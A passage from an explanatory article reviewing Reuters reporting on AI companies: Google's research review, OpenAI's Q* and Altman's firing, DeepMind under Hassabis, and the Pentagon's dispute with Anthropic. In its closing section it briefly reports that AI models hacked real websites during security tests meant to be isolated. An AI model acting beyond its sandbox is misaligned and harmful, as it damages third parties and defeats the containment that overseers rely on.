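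Two months later Reuters obtained stronger evidence about the third paper. *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) described an email that Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's authors, sent to hundreds of colleagues. He wrote that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits, such as changing "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks." He said they had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content.

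Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had corrected inaccurate legal terms. That could explain why the lawyers removed "breach," which has a legal meaning, but it doesn't explain well why they replaced "concerns" with "considerations."

The same article drew on a recording of a February 2021 staff meeting, whose content two sources confirmed. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Another executive, Maggie Johnson, said Google would introduce a questionnaire by the end of June to assess projects for risk, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Google had meanwhile fired Mitchell for moving files outside the company. She said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

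Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) confirmed that the company had updated its research review to make it more consistent and transparent. It described the change as a response to the departure of "a prominent researcher," presumably Gebru, so it is hard to know how much the reporting contributed. A more consistent process could still require authors to soften criticism of Google.

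Carlini stayed for four more years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind, whose chief executive Dastin profiled that year, for its rival Anthropic. In a post also titled *Career Update*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison attributed the decision partly to difficulties in publishing research. By then Google had merged Carlini's old research group into DeepMind, so those difficulties may have had little to do with the 2020 procedure.

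### Amazon's lobbying and Clearview AI

In November 2021 Dastin, Chris Kirkham and Aditya Kalra published *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, which used confidential company documents to show that Amazon had killed or weakened protections in more than three dozen state bills. Slashdot's summary, *The Amazon Lobbyists Who Kill US Consumer Privacy Protections*, highlighted Virginia, where lawmakers passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. In March 2022 Dave and Dastin reported that Ukraine's defense ministry had begun using software from Clearview AI, an American company that matches faces against billions of photos from the internet. Their source was Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, who had offered the service to Ukraine for free. One critic warned in the article that a false match in wartime could get a civilian killed.

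## What has he reported on OpenAI, DeepMind, AI chips and AI policy since 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to rush the chatbot out after hearing that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, was building one too, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Daily Sabah. Two weeks after the release, Dastin, Krystal Hu and Paresh Dave reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion, far more than the company had forecast.

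### The letter and Q*

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and its members were reluctant to explain why. More than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and Altman was back within days. The day after his return, Reuters published a partial explanation in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023). Several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing. According to two anonymous sources, the researchers warned in their letter of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity.

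The report tied the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). One source said some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The reporters equated AGI with superintelligence, which made the discovery sound more alarming because many researchers use that word only for AI far beyond human ability.

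Given vast computing resources, Q* solved certain math problems, though only at the level of grade-school students. The source said this made researchers very optimistic about its future. Language models write by predicting the next word, which works well when many different answers would be acceptable. But a math problem usually has one right answer, and one bad step can make the answer wrong, so steady success at math suggests that a model can reason.

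But GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, already answered 92% of the questions correctly on a standard test of grade-school word problems. If the source was right that Q* excited researchers, it was probably because of how it reached its answers or how fast it was improving. The article has no details on either.

### How well supported was the story?

Tong and colleagues acknowledged that Reuters had not seen the letter. The researchers who wrote it did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and the sources did not specify which dangers it described. Only one person had described Q*'s abilities, and Reuters could not verify them.

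One source said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had mentioned Q* to employees and told them that a letter had gone to the board. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Murati had only told employees what the media were about to report, and had not commented on its accuracy. If so, she may have learned of the story from the reporters' questions, and her message would not independently confirm what the two sources had told them.

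Tong and colleagues called the letter a "key development" ahead of the firing, but the sources described it as one factor in a longer list of grievances. The headline gives only the order of events, with the warning coming "ahead of" the firing, but many readers will have taken the warning as the cause.

Almost immediately, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that research progress had played no part in the firing. This person was anonymous, as were Reuters' two sources. Both accounts could be true if the letter reached only one director. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sat on the board and would have been an obvious person for worried researchers to write to. That is speculation, and nobody has published the letter.

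### What later accounts say about the firing

Later accounts mostly concern whether the directors could trust Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft had run without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Murati, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did.

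The summary doesn't include Q* or a letter from researchers. A short summary of an excerpt could easily leave out a minor grievance, so the omission is weak evidence against the Reuters report. But the episodes it includes would explain the firing without any scientific discovery. Even the two about safety mainly concern what Altman told the board.

Two participants have given similar accounts. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented things to it for years. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying."

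In March 2024, OpenAI said that the law firm WilmerHale, which had reviewed the firing for the company, found that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That finding would rule out even the claim that the letter was one factor among several. But OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman was running the company again by then.

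There is some evidence that the directors were thinking about safety. After firing their chief executive, they spoke briefly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies under his leadership, according to Daily Sabah. Amodei had left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. But he had also been OpenAI's vice president of research, and the directors needed a new chief executive, so the talks are weak evidence of why they fired the old one.

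### What became of Q*

Later events gave more support to the technical part of the story. In July 2024 Tong and another Reuters colleague, Katie Paul, reported that OpenAI had renamed Q* "Strawberry" and was using it to improve its models' reasoning. That September OpenAI released o1, widely reported to be the product of Strawberry. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. Math suits this kind of training because a computer can check the final answer.

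On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Daily Sabah reports that Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers onto reasoning models around the end of 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success. The optimism one source described in 2023, when Q* was still doing grade-school math, therefore looks justified.

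This makes it more likely that the source knew the project well. It doesn't confirm that anyone wrote to the board about the project, or that the letter influenced the directors. The evidence suggests that Q* was real and important, that a letter may well have existed, and that Altman would probably have lost his job even without it.

### Demis Hassabis and Google's profits

In November 2025 Dastin profiled Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London and ran it after Google bought it in 2014. For the profile, Reuters interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of other people from the industry and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet did not make Hassabis available. Many of the sources were anonymous, but Dastin usually said how many people were behind each claim, so readers can see which claims are best supported.

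The profile portrays Hassabis as a visionary scientist whose pursuit of AGI and desire for control sometimes worked against Google's commercial interests. Ten people said he and his co-founders had tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference. Several said he believed only a lab detached from Google's profit motive could make sure AI was developed responsibly. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff they planned to break away. Alphabet's executives refused because they considered AI too strategic and because DeepMind's only customer was Google.

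Dastin also revealed, with confirmation from four people, that OpenAI had approached Hassabis around 2019. Two of them described a dinner in Silicon Valley where an OpenAI executive proposed that whichever lab neared AGI should tell the other, and that the two should then work together. The aim was to keep either lab from cutting corners on safety. Hassabis preferred that DeepMind continue on its own.

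Earlier in the article, Dastin called the dinner proposal an offer to create a "joint venture," which suggests a shared business. The proposal sounds more like a promise to cooperate later, and it fits OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and start assisting it. Google and OpenAI did not reply to questions about the discussions.

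Reuters also reported on a DeepMind project to apply AI to financial trading. In 2015, DeepMind began talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about a venture they called "DeepTick." According to meeting notes that one person read to Reuters, Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo program and said its mission was to "solve" intelligence and then everything else. DeepMind later continued the project alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers, but the effort faded. Google declined to comment on the project but said that its teams pursue "a myriad of projects" and prioritize those with the most impact.

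The evidence that Hassabis cost Google money is weaker than the evidence that he wanted independence. Former employees said that markets proved difficult even for AI, and one said that the system beat the market only at times, and in simulations. The project might have lost money even with his full support. Google's most famous missed opportunity, the Transformer, came from Google Brain, a separate unit that Hassabis did not run at the time. Google published the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017 but was slow to turn it into a chatbot.

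The accounts DeepMind filed in Britain record more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all from other parts of Google. Because these are payments within one group of companies, they are a poor measure of what DeepMind's work was worth to Google's customers.

Hassabis has since given up day-to-day control. On August 5, 2026, he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chairman (Sen, 2026, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge without the title of chief executive and reports directly to Pichai. Jeff Dean, who in 2021 had called Google's "sensitive topics" review confusing, announced moments later that he was leaving. Employees saw the new structure as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, the opposite of what Hassabis had sought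 for years.

### Intel's lost discount

In October 2024 Dastin and several colleagues examined Intel under Pat Gelsinger, who had become chief executive in 2021 and promised to restore the American company's lead in making chips. Intel relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for some of its production. The reporters found that Gelsinger had offended TSMC with public remarks about Taiwan's stability, and that Intel lost a discount of about 40%, which raised the price it paid TSMC by about two-thirds. Gelsinger left Intel at the start of December, but the company had by then announced a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion, so the board had reasons to replace him that were unrelated to the article.

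### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026, Seetharaman, Jeans and Dastin reported in *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* that the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over a contract worth up to $200 million. Three people said the two sides disagreed about safeguards that would prevent the government from using Anthropic's AI to target weapons autonomously or conduct surveillance within the United States. Six people said the talks had reached a standstill.

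Anthropic's representatives had raised concerns that its tools could help to spy on Americans or to target weapons without enough human oversight. Pentagon officials argued that they should be free to use commercial AI regardless of a company's usage policy, as long as they obey US law.

The Pentagon could not simply ignore the policy. Some of the sources said that Anthropic trains its models to avoid steps that might lead to harm, and that Anthropic staff would have to retool them for military use. A contract that allowed every lawful use would have limited value if the model still refused some of those uses.

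Anthropic's public statement described "productive discussions" with the department, but the sources gave a very different account, which events soon supported. Anthropic lost the contract within a month of the Reuters report. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts. The United States had never before applied the label to an American company, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*.

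OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Altman said it contained the same two limits Anthropic had asked for, although OpenAI had also agreed to "any lawful purpose." Kahn found it unclear how both could be true and suggested that the contract might only refer to limits already in US law and military policy. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

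Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

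On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail, and it rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

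The administration has sent mixed signals about Anthropic. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic," but a day later Pentagon official Emil Michael replied that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### Bill Gates's proposal

Reuters published Dastin's interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates on August 26, 2026. Gates said he hoped to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping later that year to propose joint efforts against the risks of AI. He thought China might agree to restrict the release of potentially dangerous models if the United States did so first. He also wanted countries to monitor AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks, and said this monitoring would not hinder any company's development.

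Gates had been more optimistic in January. Since then, AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked real websites during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. He said these incidents "should blow people's minds." In a blog post the same day, he called for a new international organization that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

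Hassabis had proposed a body modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, to develop and run national security tests of AI. Gates was open to the idea but called the debate about it "silly," because governments first have to decide which findings about an AI model should lead to which action. He did not offer such criteria in the interview. He was confident that "the whole world would go along" with limits if the two countries led. China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters, and there is no sign in the article that Beijing would agree.
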